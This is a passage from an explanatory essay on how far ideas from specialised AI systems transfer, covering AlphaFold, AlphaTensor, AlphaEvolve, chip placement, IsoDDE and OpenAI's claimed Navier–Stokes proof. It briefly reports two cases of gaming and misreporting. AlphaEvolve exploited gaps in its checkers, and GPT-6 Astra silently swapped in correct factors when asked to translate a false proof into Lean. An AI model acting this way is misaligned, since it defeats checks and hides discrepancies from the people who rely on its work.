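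The comparison suggests that the network's design, rather than a larger collection of structures, produced much of the improvement. But even the smallest run, which used few laboratory structures, still needed a great deal of evolutionary data in the form of aligned sequences from enormous databases, one of which covers 2.2 billion proteins.

Ahdritz and colleagues also withheld whole families of shapes from training. Many proteins are built from coils called helices and flat arrangements called sheets. A network trained almost entirely on helical proteins scored 0.689 on the standard test set, and one trained almost entirely on sheets scored 0.713. Variety still mattered, since a network trained on 5% of the known fold types scored 0.567, compared with 0.806 for one trained on all the available types.

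These results make the design a good candidate for related problems with little data, such as RNA, for which the main public archive held only 1,664 structures. They are weaker evidence that the design would work outside molecular biology, where there may be no equivalent of the aligned sequences.

The design also has limits within biology. According to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, Bryant and Noé retrained the AlphaFold 2 architecture without any alternative protein shapes, then tested it on predicting them. It predicted 57% correctly, mostly those involving small or moderate changes, but failed systematically on proteins that switch between two very different folds.

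### AlQuraishi on science and engineering

AlQuraishi, whose group later helped build OpenFold, distinguished scientific problems from engineering problems in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), written soon after that year's contest. An engineering problem may need huge resources, but competent experts know what has to be done. With a scientific problem, nobody knows how to reach a solution, which may turn out to be easy or take a century. He considered predicting the shape of a single protein chain a scientific problem that AlphaFold 2 had largely solved. He thought that harder cases, such as complexes of several proteins, had become engineering problems.

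He made an exception for how a protein folds, which he still considered a scientific problem. Later tests support his view. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* reports that AlphaFold 2 was only about 61% accurate when researchers used it to classify how proteins fold. A program can predict a protein's final shape extremely well without explaining how the protein folds into it.

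AlQuraishi initially had few details of the method. He became more impressed after reviewing the papers in 2021, and wrote that AlphaFold 2 contained "numerous conceptual innovations that have nothing to do with compute power". Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's specialised processors, which is modest compared with the game-playing projects. He thought the academic community would have needed at least five or six years to match AlphaFold 2, and that universities would find DeepMind's professional software engineering the hardest thing to copy.

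His distinction doesn't settle whether the method is general, because an original idea can be useful only for proteins. But he thought one principle applied more widely. Researchers, including his own group, had tried to make networks obey geometric rules by writing the rules in as mathematical constraints. AlphaFold 2 instead arranges its connections so that information can pass between quantities that constrain one another. He recommends this for any problem where people have a lot of domain knowledge. Testing the advice would mean comparing the two approaches on problems outside biology.

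### What AlphaFold 3 kept

DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in 2024. It predicts the structures of complexes that include DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins, and its design is a natural test of which parts of earlier versions were essential.

| Part of AlphaFold 2 | Related earlier idea | In AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention over aligned sequences | Attention along rows and columns, from image processing | Much reduced |
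| Triangle updates | The triangle inequality in geometry | Kept |
| Structure module | Networks for molecules that handle rotation | Replaced |
| Recycling | Repeated refinement in computer vision | Kept |
| Self-distillation | A training method for image recognition | Kept, using predictions from several models |

DeepMind replaced the Evoformer with a simpler stack, the Pairformer, which works mainly on pairs of residues and doesn't carry the table of aligned sequences through every block. It also replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, like those that generate images. The diffusion model has no built-in rule for handling rotation, so DeepMind trained it on randomly rotated copies of each structure. The small effect of invariant point attention, which had surprised AlQuraishi, was therefore a good clue that DeepMind could later remove it.

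Most of the ideas in the table that have a clear origin in AI moved from general AI into biology. Far fewer ideas have moved from biology into general AI. The best candidates are the triangle updates. The Triplet Graph Transformer (2024) uses similar three-way updates, mainly for small molecules but also for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities). This is some evidence of use outside biology, but there is far more for residual layers and attention.

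Even within biology, specialised components may become less important. Apple's SimpleFold has a simpler architecture than AlphaFold 2 and does not use aligned sequences. But Apple trained it partly on structures predicted by earlier systems, so its success would not show that AlphaFold 2 was unnecessary.

### Matrix multiplication as a game

AlphaTensor, which DeepMind published in 2022, reused a method from games to look for mathematical results. Its task was to multiply matrices (rectangular grids of numbers) using as few multiplications as possible. For two 2-by-2 matrices with rows (a, b), (c, d) and (e, f), (g, h), the school method calculates

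ae + bg, af + bh, ce + dg, cf + dh

which takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

- m₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- m₂ = (c + d)e
- m₃ = a(f − h)
- m₄ = d(g − e)
- m₅ = (a + b)h
- m₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- m₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The four entries of the answer are then m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, m₃ + m₅, m₂ + m₄, and m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆. For example, the second is af − ah + ah + bh, which simplifies to af + bh as required.

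Strassen's method needs more additions, but it also works when each letter stands for a block of a larger matrix, and adding two blocks takes much less computation than multiplying them. Applying the method twice multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Applying it repeatedly makes the number of multiplications for n-by-n matrices grow roughly as n^2.81 instead of n³.

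Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, explain how the search becomes a game. For 2-by-2 matrices, the state is a tensor, a 4-by-4-by-4 block of numbers. Each cell records whether the product of one entry from the first matrix and one from the second belongs in a particular entry of the answer. At the start, eight cells contain 1 and the other 56 contain 0. On each move, the player chooses one multiplication, such as (c + d)e, and the entries of the answer it contributes to, then subtracts its contribution from the block. The player wins by turning every cell into 0, and fewer moves give a higher reward.

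AlphaTensor, an agent based on AlphaZero, learned by playing this game. DeepMind also gave it practice puzzles made by adding up random moves, so that each had a known solution. That adaptation depends on the structure of tensors, but the central loop came from board games, which is good evidence that the loop transfers to other problems.

### How long did the records last?

Some of AlphaTensor's best-known results are for arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. There it found ways to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49, and 5-by-5 matrices with 96 instead of 98. It also improved some results in ordinary arithmetic, such as reducing the count from 80 to 76 for a 4-by-5 matrix times a 5-by-5 matrix.

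Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer lowered the 5-by-5 figure from 96 to 95 by modifying AlphaTensor's own solution. They then developed a simple random search that needs no neural network. Suppose that two multiplications share a factor x, with xy contributing to the combination of answer entries p and xw contributing to q. Their search can replace them using the identity

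xy·p + xw·q = x(y + w)·p + xw·(q − p)

Each such change keeps the number of multiplications the same, but after many changes, two multiplications may become similar enough to merge. This method and its extensions later set their own records. In 2025, using a version that exploits symmetry, Moosbauer and Michael Poole found a way to multiply 5-by-5 matrices in ordinary arithmetic with 93 multiplications.

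AlphaTensor's new algorithms were real mathematical results, but some of them could have been found without its elaborate search. Later work had the benefit of hindsight, as it did in olympiad geometry, because Kauers and Moosbauer's first improvement started from an AlphaTensor solution and AlphaTensor's success drew attention to the problem.

In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Google DeepMind described it as the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in this setting in 56 years. AlphaTensor's earlier method used 47 but worked only in arithmetic modulo 2.

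Critics pointed out that older methods already used 48 or fewer. Shmuel Winograd had published this trick in 1968:

ae + bg = (a + g)(b + e) − ab − eg

It uses three multiplications instead of two, but ab depends only on a row of the first matrix and eg only on a column of the second, so both can be reused. For 4-by-4 matrices, each of the 16 entries of the answer needs two new products, or 32 in all. The rows need eight more and the columns another eight, for a total of 48. Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46 in 1970.

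These methods require xy to equal yx. That holds for ordinary and complex numbers but fails when x and y are blocks of a matrix, so people can't apply the methods repeatedly as they can Strassen's. AlphaEvolve's method has no such restriction. The older work therefore refutes the claim that nobody could multiply 4-by-4 matrices of numbers with fewer than 49 multiplications, but not DeepMind's narrower claim.

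AlphaEvolve's use of complex numbers also turned out to be unnecessary. Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic produced a 48-multiplication version without them. The practical effect is small. Repeated use of a 48-multiplication method lowers the exponent, which describes how the number of operations grows with matrix size, from about 2.81 to 2.79. Mathematicians had long known methods with much lower exponents, but those are useful only for impossibly large matrices.

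### AlphaDev's sorting routines

AlphaDev (2023) also adapted AlphaZero, to write short sorting programs in assembly language, the low-level instructions a processor carries out. Each move adds an instruction, and the reward depends on whether the program sorts correctly and how quickly it runs.

AlphaDev shortened the routine for sorting three numbers from 18 instructions to 17. The existing routine calculated the smallest of A, B and C, but an earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C, so calculating the smallest of A and B was enough. AlphaDev also shortened the routine for sorting five numbers from 46 instructions to 42.

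Engineers added the routines to LLVM's standard C++ library, where programmers could use them without knowing about AlphaDev. DeepMind reported speed gains of up to 70% for short sequences but only about 1.7% for sequences of more than 250,000 items. A large sort uses the small routines for a limited part of its work, and the way it divides up the rest did not change.

The new routines are specific to short lists and to one type of processor. The search procedure is more general, since DeepMind also used it to speed up hashing, a way of turning data into short codes for quick lookup. However, both tasks involve small programs that can be tested automatically for correctness and speed.

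### AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems

The study of 67 problems offers much broader evidence, because the problems came from analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory and included both solved and unsolved ones. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answers on most and improved several, but fell short on others. Georgiev and colleagues also report the failures, even for problems they tried only briefly, which makes the study much better evidence of breadth than a selection of records would be.

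The team usually had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for a mathematical object instead of programs that output one directly. Each program might have 100 seconds to improve on the best object found so far. The language model writes a search program once, and that program can test millions of possibilities without calling the model again. For other problems, the team scored each program on many sizes of the problem at once, to encourage a rule that works for all of them.

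One such problem concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, with coordinates that run from 0 to p − 1 and wrap around, AlphaEvolve found a set of at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, for primes p that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. When p is 5, this is 53 of the 125 points. The formula is new, but its two largest terms match an earlier result, so it improves only the small remainder. Google's reasoning system Deep Think proved the formula, and AlphaProof turned the proof into one that a computer can check.

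Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average, much less than the team would expect with traditional methods. But people still had to supply several things:

- They turned the question into a score. When the task was to make cylinders touch, scoring the distances between them worked better than counting contacts, because the program could tell when it was getting closer.
- They wrote the checker. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited its gaps, for instance when a condition had to hold everywhere but the checker tested only certain points.
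- They chose what to show the system. To get a rule for all sizes, it often helped to reveal good solutions for small sizes only.
- They gave mathematical advice. AlphaEvolve always did much better with an expert in the particular problem than with someone who was not.

An experiment with Nikodym sets shows that a small hint can be enough. In a two-dimensional grid of q² points, a set is a Nikodym set if every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out a number of points proportional to q log q. The team then told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, without explaining how, and it eventually found sets that did so. For q = 10,201, ignoring constants, this raises the number of points left out from about 94,000 to about a million.

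People also improved on what the system found. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve built a Nikodym set from complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. The mathematicians got a better result by using simpler surfaces and adding ideas from probability. This led to a separate paper by one of them, Terence Tao. AlphaEvolve deserves part of the credit for that discovery, but its output was only a starting point.

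The results on the 67 problems are strong evidence that one procedure can help in many branches of mathematics when answers can be scored clearly. They are weaker evidence for the value of AlphaEvolve's way of evolving programs, since plain repeated sampling had matched such systems on several similar problems. The study compared models and amounts of parallel computing, but it did not run a simpler search on all 67 problems with the same checkers and advice. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at finding the right combination of standard ideas and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

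## What can be judged when the details are unpublished?

The conclusions people can draw about a system depend on which details its developer withholds. For example, DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's design in detail but did not disclose AlphaEvolve's budget.

### Which gap blocks which judgement

| Not published | What outsiders cannot judge without it |
|---|---|
| Code | Whether details missing from the description produced part of the gain |
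| Weights of the trained network | How the system does on cases the developer did not choose, unless the developer offers access |
| Training data | Whether the test cases were really new, and how much the data contributed |
| Compute | Whether an older method would do as well on the same budget |
| Failed runs | How often the system succeeds |
| Prompts (the instructions to a model) | How much of the solution people put into the question |
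| Human help | Whether the system would succeed without experts to choose, steer and correct |

A developer can withhold all of these and still let people use the system. Suppose outsiders write 100 new puzzles, and a paid service solves 70 of them at $2 each. They have measured its ability, its price and its performance on new cases, but they can't tell which part of the system was responsible because they can't remove a part and retrain the system. The price may also be a poor guide to the compute used, since a company can sell below cost or charge a large margin.

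### Rebuilding AlphaZero's Go player

DeepMind published the algorithms behind AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero but not the trained networks, the full code or every setting. For example, the 2017 AlphaGo Zero paper gave the formula for choosing which move to search next, but not the value of the constant that controls how much the search explores.

In 2019, Yuandong Tian and colleagues at Facebook described ELF OpenGo, their rebuild of DeepMind's Go player. They listed their settings beside DeepMind's, marked the ones DeepMind had left ambiguous or unspecified, and chose their own values for those. Their program won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. Another group could therefore build a superhuman player without knowing DeepMind's exact values for those settings.

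The rebuild also allowed experiments that DeepMind's papers did not report. In one, the team mistakenly trained a version in which the error in predicting moves counted for only 1/362 of its normal weight, so the network learned almost entirely from who won. It reached roughly the level of a strong amateur and then nearly stopped improving, which suggests that a search guided only by a value network has a fairly low ceiling in Go.

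ELF OpenGo could not show whether its rebuilt version of AlphaZero was as strong as the original, because nobody outside DeepMind had the original to play against. The rebuild also took about 2,000 graphics processors, so only a few groups could have done the same.

A successful rebuild is easier to interpret than a failed one. If ELF OpenGo had played badly, the reason could have been that DeepMind's method was weaker than reported or that Tian and colleagues had guessed a setting wrong. Researchers have argued for years over the same ambiguity in chip design.

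### The dispute over chip placement

A computer chip contains large components called macros, such as blocks of memory, and millions of much smaller ones. Their positions affect the chip's speed, size and power use. In *Nature* in 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google presented a reinforcement learning program that places the macros one at a time. They reported that it took under six hours and produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts. The program tried to minimise a quick estimate of a layout's quality:

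cost = wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density

Congestion measures how many wires compete for the same space, density measures how tightly the components are packed, and λ and γ set the weight of each. Google also claimed that practice on earlier chips (pre-training) helped the program place the components of a new one.

Google later released part of the code. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, reconstructed the missing parts and published a comparison in 2023. It included simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and accepts harmful ones less and less often. Annealing generally scored better than Google's program on the measure being minimised, and a commercial tool generally produced better finished layouts. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who worked at Synopsys, a company that sells such tools, collected these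 and other objections, including that Google's program started from component positions that commercial software had already calculated.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego test had not run their method as published. They said it had skipped pre-training, used a twentieth as many machines to collect experience and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early, and used older chip technology. They also said the starting positions served only to group small components and were not essential. Kahng's group had said it could not repeat the pre-training because the 20 chip blocks Google trained on were private. Google answered that anyone could pre-train the released program on other chips, and in 2024 it published a pre-trained network. *Nature* investigated the paper and added an addendum but did not retract it.

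Google's points are serious, because a test without pre-training can't refute a claim about the benefits of pre-training. But the critics' results do indicate that the reinforcement learning procedure alone, on a university's budget, is no better than a much simpler method. Google says it has used the program's layouts in several generations of its processors. That is good evidence that the layouts are usable, but annealing might have produced equally good layouts for the same chips.

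To settle the matter, somebody would have to pre-train Google's program on a public collection of modern chips, give annealing and the commercial tools the same budget, and compare finished layouts of chips that none of the developers had seen. If pre-training clearly helped on those chips, Google's claim about transfer would be much stronger. Nobody else can check the 2021 figures directly without Google's original blocks.

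### AlphaProof before and after its paper

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together scored 28 of 42 points at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. Two mathematicians marked the solutions. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before.

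From the announcement alone, people could already judge the result and some of its limits. Staff had translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for a problem, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. DeepMind also outlined the method, in which a language model proposed proof steps and a learning loop based on AlphaZero reinforced the steps that led to proofs. The system had trained on about a million problems that another model translated into Lean, and it kept training during the contest on variants of the contest problems.

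But the announcement contained no measurements of how much each part contributed, so readers could not tell whether AlphaZero's loop, the supply of practice problems or the training on variants mattered most. The amount of compute used was also unknown.

The *Nature* paper of November 2025 supplied much of this information. The network had about 3 billion parameters. The translating model had produced many versions of each of the million problems, giving about 80 million Lean statements. The main training took roughly 80,000 processor-days on Google's specialised chips, and each contest problem took hundreds of processor-days. DeepMind also reported results with short searches, long searches, and extra training on variants. Training on variants helped on hard problems that longer searches had not solved, but it took much more computation.

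The paper strengthens the case for AlphaProof as evidence of transfer, because it shows in detail how a training loop from board games works on formal proofs. It also shows that the loop depended on much else, including 80 million practice statements, without which someone with AlphaZero's algorithm could not have expected the same result. DeepMind published pseudocode (an outline of the program for human readers) but not the trained network, so outsiders still couldn't rerun the system or test it with parts removed.

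### IsoDDE

Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company, announced a successor to AlphaFold 3 on 10 February 2026. The Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE) predicts how proteins interact with possible drugs. Its 27-page technical report covers the results in detail but barely describes the method.

Isomorphic Labs (2026) made four main claims:

- On the hardest part of a benchmark called Runs N' Poses, where the proteins and drug molecules differ most from the training examples, IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3.
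- On 334 pairs of an antibody and its target, it made high-quality predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2, an open system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.
- It predicted how strongly molecules bind to proteins more accurately than other neural networks on three public benchmarks, and could outperform slow calculations based on physics.
- Given only the amino acid sequence of the protein cereblon, it located both a well-known binding site and a hidden one that laboratory researchers had just reported.

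These are the company's own figures, and the ratios don't show absolute accuracy. Doubling AlphaFold 3's accuracy could mean going from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%, a difference that would matter a lot to someone designing a drug. The company ran the antibody comparison with increasing amounts of compute at prediction time, so a fair comparison should also state how much each system used.

In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, outside researcher Mohammed AlQuraishi called IsoDDE a major advance. He was especially impressed by its accuracy on molecules very unlike its training data and thought the company "must've done something pretty novel", but added that outsiders knew none of the details. His views on AlphaFold 2 had shifted once he could read its methods.

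Diego del Alamo, a computational biologist at the drug company Takeda, pointed to another possible explanation. Isomorphic had made extensive efforts to get access to pharmaceutical companies' private structures, and nobody outside Isomorphic knew how much those efforts had helped. This weakens AlQuraishi's inference, because a molecule unlike anything in the public databases may still resemble one in a private collection. A high score would then reflect that resemblance rather than an ability to handle new molecules.

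Gabriele Corso, one of the developers of Boltz-2, doubted that private data had been essential to Isomorphic's models, because his own team was still making large gains with public data. His view is informed, but his evidence is indirect because it comes from a different system. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, called the models "profoundly different" from other efforts and attributed the advance to a combination of compute, data and algorithms. He had no plans to reveal the details.

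All of these views are compatible with the published numbers. Outsiders with access to IsoDDE could test it on structures that laboratories determine later, which would settle how well it predicts. To learn why it predicts that well, they would need to compare the same network trained with and without the private data. An open system that matched IsoDDE on the same cases using only public data would give a partial answer. It would show that this level of accuracy doesn't require private data, although IsoDDE might still have used private data to reach it.

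### OpenAI's olympiad system of 2025

Unlike Isomorphic, which makes a specialised tool, OpenAI claimed that the method behind its result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was general. That July, it announced that an unreleased language model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The model worked within the contestants' time limits, without the internet or other tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists marked the proofs for OpenAI.

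OpenAI published its model's olympiad proofs, so any competent mathematician could check them. It attributed the success to advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and in using more computation while answering, and said it had not relied on a narrow method for the contest. Checking the proofs does not confirm this explanation, because a model with months of special olympiad training could have written the same proofs. OpenAI also did not publish a compute figure.

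In August 2025 OpenAI reported a gold-medal score at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, using models that it said it had not trained for the event. Success in a second field is better evidence of a general method than a repeated claim. However, contest programs and many mathematical answers are easy to score automatically, so the same method could work in both contests but fail where answers are hard to check. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think also scored 35 points at the 2025 mathematics olympiad, so OpenAI's unpublished method was not the only one able to reach that score.

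### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow must stay smooth or can develop a singularity, in which the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a singularity can form in a fluid that starts at rest, when a smooth outside force acts on it. An unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra produced the proof.

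OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says a good deal about the work around the model:

- About 10,000 agents, which are copies of the model that can use tools and exchange messages, worked on the problem at the same time. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
- They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.
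- Staff began the project after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. They gave different versions of the question to different groups of agents.
- When a smaller group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity (internal friction), staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.
- Staff used the coding system Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
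- They switched to a further trained version of the model during the project.

The agents working on this problem produced about 130 billion tokens (pieces of text). NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that generating them would cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's prices for its best released model.

The harness, compute and human help are partly public, but the model's design and training data are not. OpenAI offered to show its prompts to two mathematicians who had been working on a related problem, but did not include them in its account. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) notes that OpenAI's mathematical papers describe no method. *A Modest Proposal*, a post on a mathematics blog at Columbia University, urged mathematicians to demand the agents, training data, prompts and dates. These details would help others use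 the approach and help settle who deserved credit.

Even if we read OpenAI's account generously, we can't tell what caused the result, because OpenAI combined a new model, thousands of cooperating agents, an enormous budget and human guidance. As with Poetiq's harness, four runs would help separate the model's effect from that of the agents. OpenAI could run GPT-6 Astra and the new model, each once as a single agent and once in the same large group. All four runs would need a problem that neither model has seen, because the solution to the original is now public.

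OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, provided some of the missing evidence. It contained 722 manuscripts from the same internal model, covering 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, and that a single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all the results. Most of the results therefore did not need a large group of agents, though Navier–Stokes may have. OpenAI put the average compute at roughly three hours of thinking by its ChatGPT Pro service.

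The number of problems attempted puts the successes in context, but dividing the 372 groups of results by the 4,000 problems attempted doesn't give a success rate, because one group can cover several problems. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, an independent panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute behind such results. OpenAI published estimates of compute and summaries of the model's reasoning on selected problems. The results are good evidence that the model can work in many areas of mathematics, but they don't show which change in its training made that possible, or whether the same change would help outside mathematics.

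### What a checked proof verifies

Lean confirms that a theorem, as written in the code, follows from the accepted axioms. A person still has to confirm that the theorem matches the original problem. Lean does not verify an accompanying proof in English or any account of how the proof was found.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show the difference with a school-level example. Take

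p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

and try to prove that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which claimed that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1, so the factors are wrong. They asked for a translation into Lean. The model silently used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the original argument is still wrong.

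They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. One step in OpenAI's written paper limits the size of a function and its first m derivatives (its rates of change, the rates of change of those, and so on) using the first m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, which makes it a weaker result, and its proof sums a different series. The paper and the Lean code also prove different limits on the effect of pressure, using substantially different arguments.

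Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the paper needs the same scrutiny from mathematicians as any other. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If they did, the result is more secure, but anyone studying the written proof to learn how the problem was solved has to check that proof separately.

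Lean is even less able to check the account of how the proof was discovered, because the same code would compile whether the agents invented the central idea, found it in the literature or received it from a person. This matters because the proof's origin is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working towards a solution with AI tools, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster told NPR that he believed OpenAI knew more about their approach than it had admitted. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. In its September account, it said its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Dated prompts, agent messages and training records could help settle the dispute.

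In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both claimed to have disproved a well-known hypothesis by the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo. He told AFP that the thinking behind a solution is often more valuable than the solution. He thought access to the model was the closest substitute for that thinking. Access would be an imperfect substitute, since users could watch the model solve new problems without learning how its developers had trained it.

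### The state of the review

Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR in September that the Lean code for OpenAI's theorem had compiled as expected and that there seemed to be a consensus that the result was correct. He also said that mathematicians could not yet learn much from the 166-page paper because it did not separate the important parts from the routine ones.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded the prize, and OpenAI says it does not intend to claim it. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (11 September 2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled. Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) explains that, under the rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication and then wait at least two years. It must also win general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute can recognise earlier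 work on which the solution crucially depended.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) still referred to "claims" that the problem had been settled. It said that the institute's principles require both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, and it defended the institute's slow pace. A Lean proof does much to establish correctness but much less to bring about that acceptance.

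On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster had already posted a 79-page paper making a stronger claim, that a singularity can form without any outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) reported later that month that nobody outside the team had yet publicly confirmed that the Lean theorem matched the problem. A numerical certificate that the proof depends on was also unreleased.

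OpenAI's work on another Millennium problem shows that a result can be checked while its explanation remains unpublished. In October the company announced that a model had proved one part of the problem, that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked that the Lean theorem matched the question and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They published about a million lines of Lean code. The 1,147-page written proof remained private, and the physicists said they did not claim to understand it fully.

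### How much should each piece of evidence change the estimate?

Bayes' rule gives a way to update an estimate when some of the evidence is missing:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

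Suppose a company announces a specialised system and, based on past experience, there is a 20% chance that its central method is general, which gives odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Outsiders then get access and find that the system does well on new problems. They judge this result twice as likely if the method is general as if it isn't, so the odds double to 0.5, a probability of 33%. Later, an independent group replaces the method with a plain substitute, retrains the system, and finds that the gains on new problems disappear. If that result is four times as likely for a general method, the odds rise to 2, a probability of 67%.

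The same calculation is easier to picture with 1,000 such systems:

| Stage | General | Not general | Share that are general |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Do well on new problems (80% and 40%) | 160 | 320 | 33% |
| Favourable ablation too (80% and 20%) | 128 | 64 | 67% |

The ratios are invented and others would be reasonable, but the table shows why an ablation is so informative. An unfavourable ablation would leave 32 general systems and 256 others, lowering the estimate from 33% to 11%. A test on new problems would change the estimate much less, because a system can also do well on them through private data, more compute or good engineering.

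Unreported failures weaken the evidence. Suppose the company runs three such tests itself and publishes only a success. With the chances in the table, at least one success occurs 99.2% of the time for a general method and 78.4% of the time for other methods. The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to about 1.27, so the estimate rises only from 20% to 24%.

Counting related results separately causes the opposite error. Treating IsoDDE's scores on drug molecules, antibodies and binding strength as three independent results that each double the odds would raise the estimate from 20% to 67% without any evidence about the cause. The three scores come from one company and may depend on the same private data, so together they should raise the odds by much less than a factor of eight.

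Secrecy could suggest that a company has a valuable new method to protect, or that it has nothing new to show. Whether either inference works depends on what the company does in other cases. If it withholds the details of every system, then all 200 general systems and all 800 others would be secret, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 20%.

Secrecy would be informative if the company hid one kind of system more often than the other. If it hid 90% of its general systems but only 60% of the rest, 180 general systems and 480 others would be secret, and the estimate would rise to 27%. The estimate would fall if the company tended to publish its general methods for prestige and hide its tuning and data. Outsiders rarely know which pattern a company follows, and it may withhold details for reasons unrelated to generality, such as patents, customers or safety.

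With strong outside tests but no ablation, the estimate in this example therefore stays at 33%. An ablation could raise it to 67% or lower it to 11%, but there is no reason to assume either result until somebody runs one.

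## Have ideas from specialised systems reached general-purpose models?

Researchers can run a transfer test in weeks, but it can take decades to see whether people who build other systems adopt an idea. Adoption is also an uncontrolled test, since people may neglect a good idea for lack of hardware or adopt a fashionable one they don't need.

The most relevant general-purpose models are large language models, which handle text on almost any subject, and especially reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before answering.

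### Descent and independent invention

When a general model uses a technique that a game program used first, its developers may have learned it from the game program, taken it from an older source, or thought of it themselves. Programmers in other fields reinvented several chess search techniques without knowing it. Four kinds of evidence help to separate these cases:

- A citation shows that developers knew of earlier work, but not that they used it. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its reasoning model R1 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its review of earlier research cites AlphaGeometry as an example of search, then contrasts R1 with such methods.
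- Shared authors can carry an idea from one project to another, but they bring many other ideas with them.
- A developer's own account may record reasoning that no paper contains, though people tidy up their memories. Other people's guesses are worth less. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicted that AI would merge the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with language models, but The Decoder could report only that one of Google's reasoning models "likely" used comparable training.
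- The same mechanism in both systems is the best evidence if the match includes an unusual detail. Many groups could think of rewarding right answers, but few would independently write down PPO's clipping rule. The algorithm that trained R1, called GRPO, contains that rule, and DeepSeek confirms that GRPO began as a simplification of PPO.

Even certain descent does not show that the earlier system was necessary, because the later developers might have found the idea elsewhere.

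### How poker programs learn

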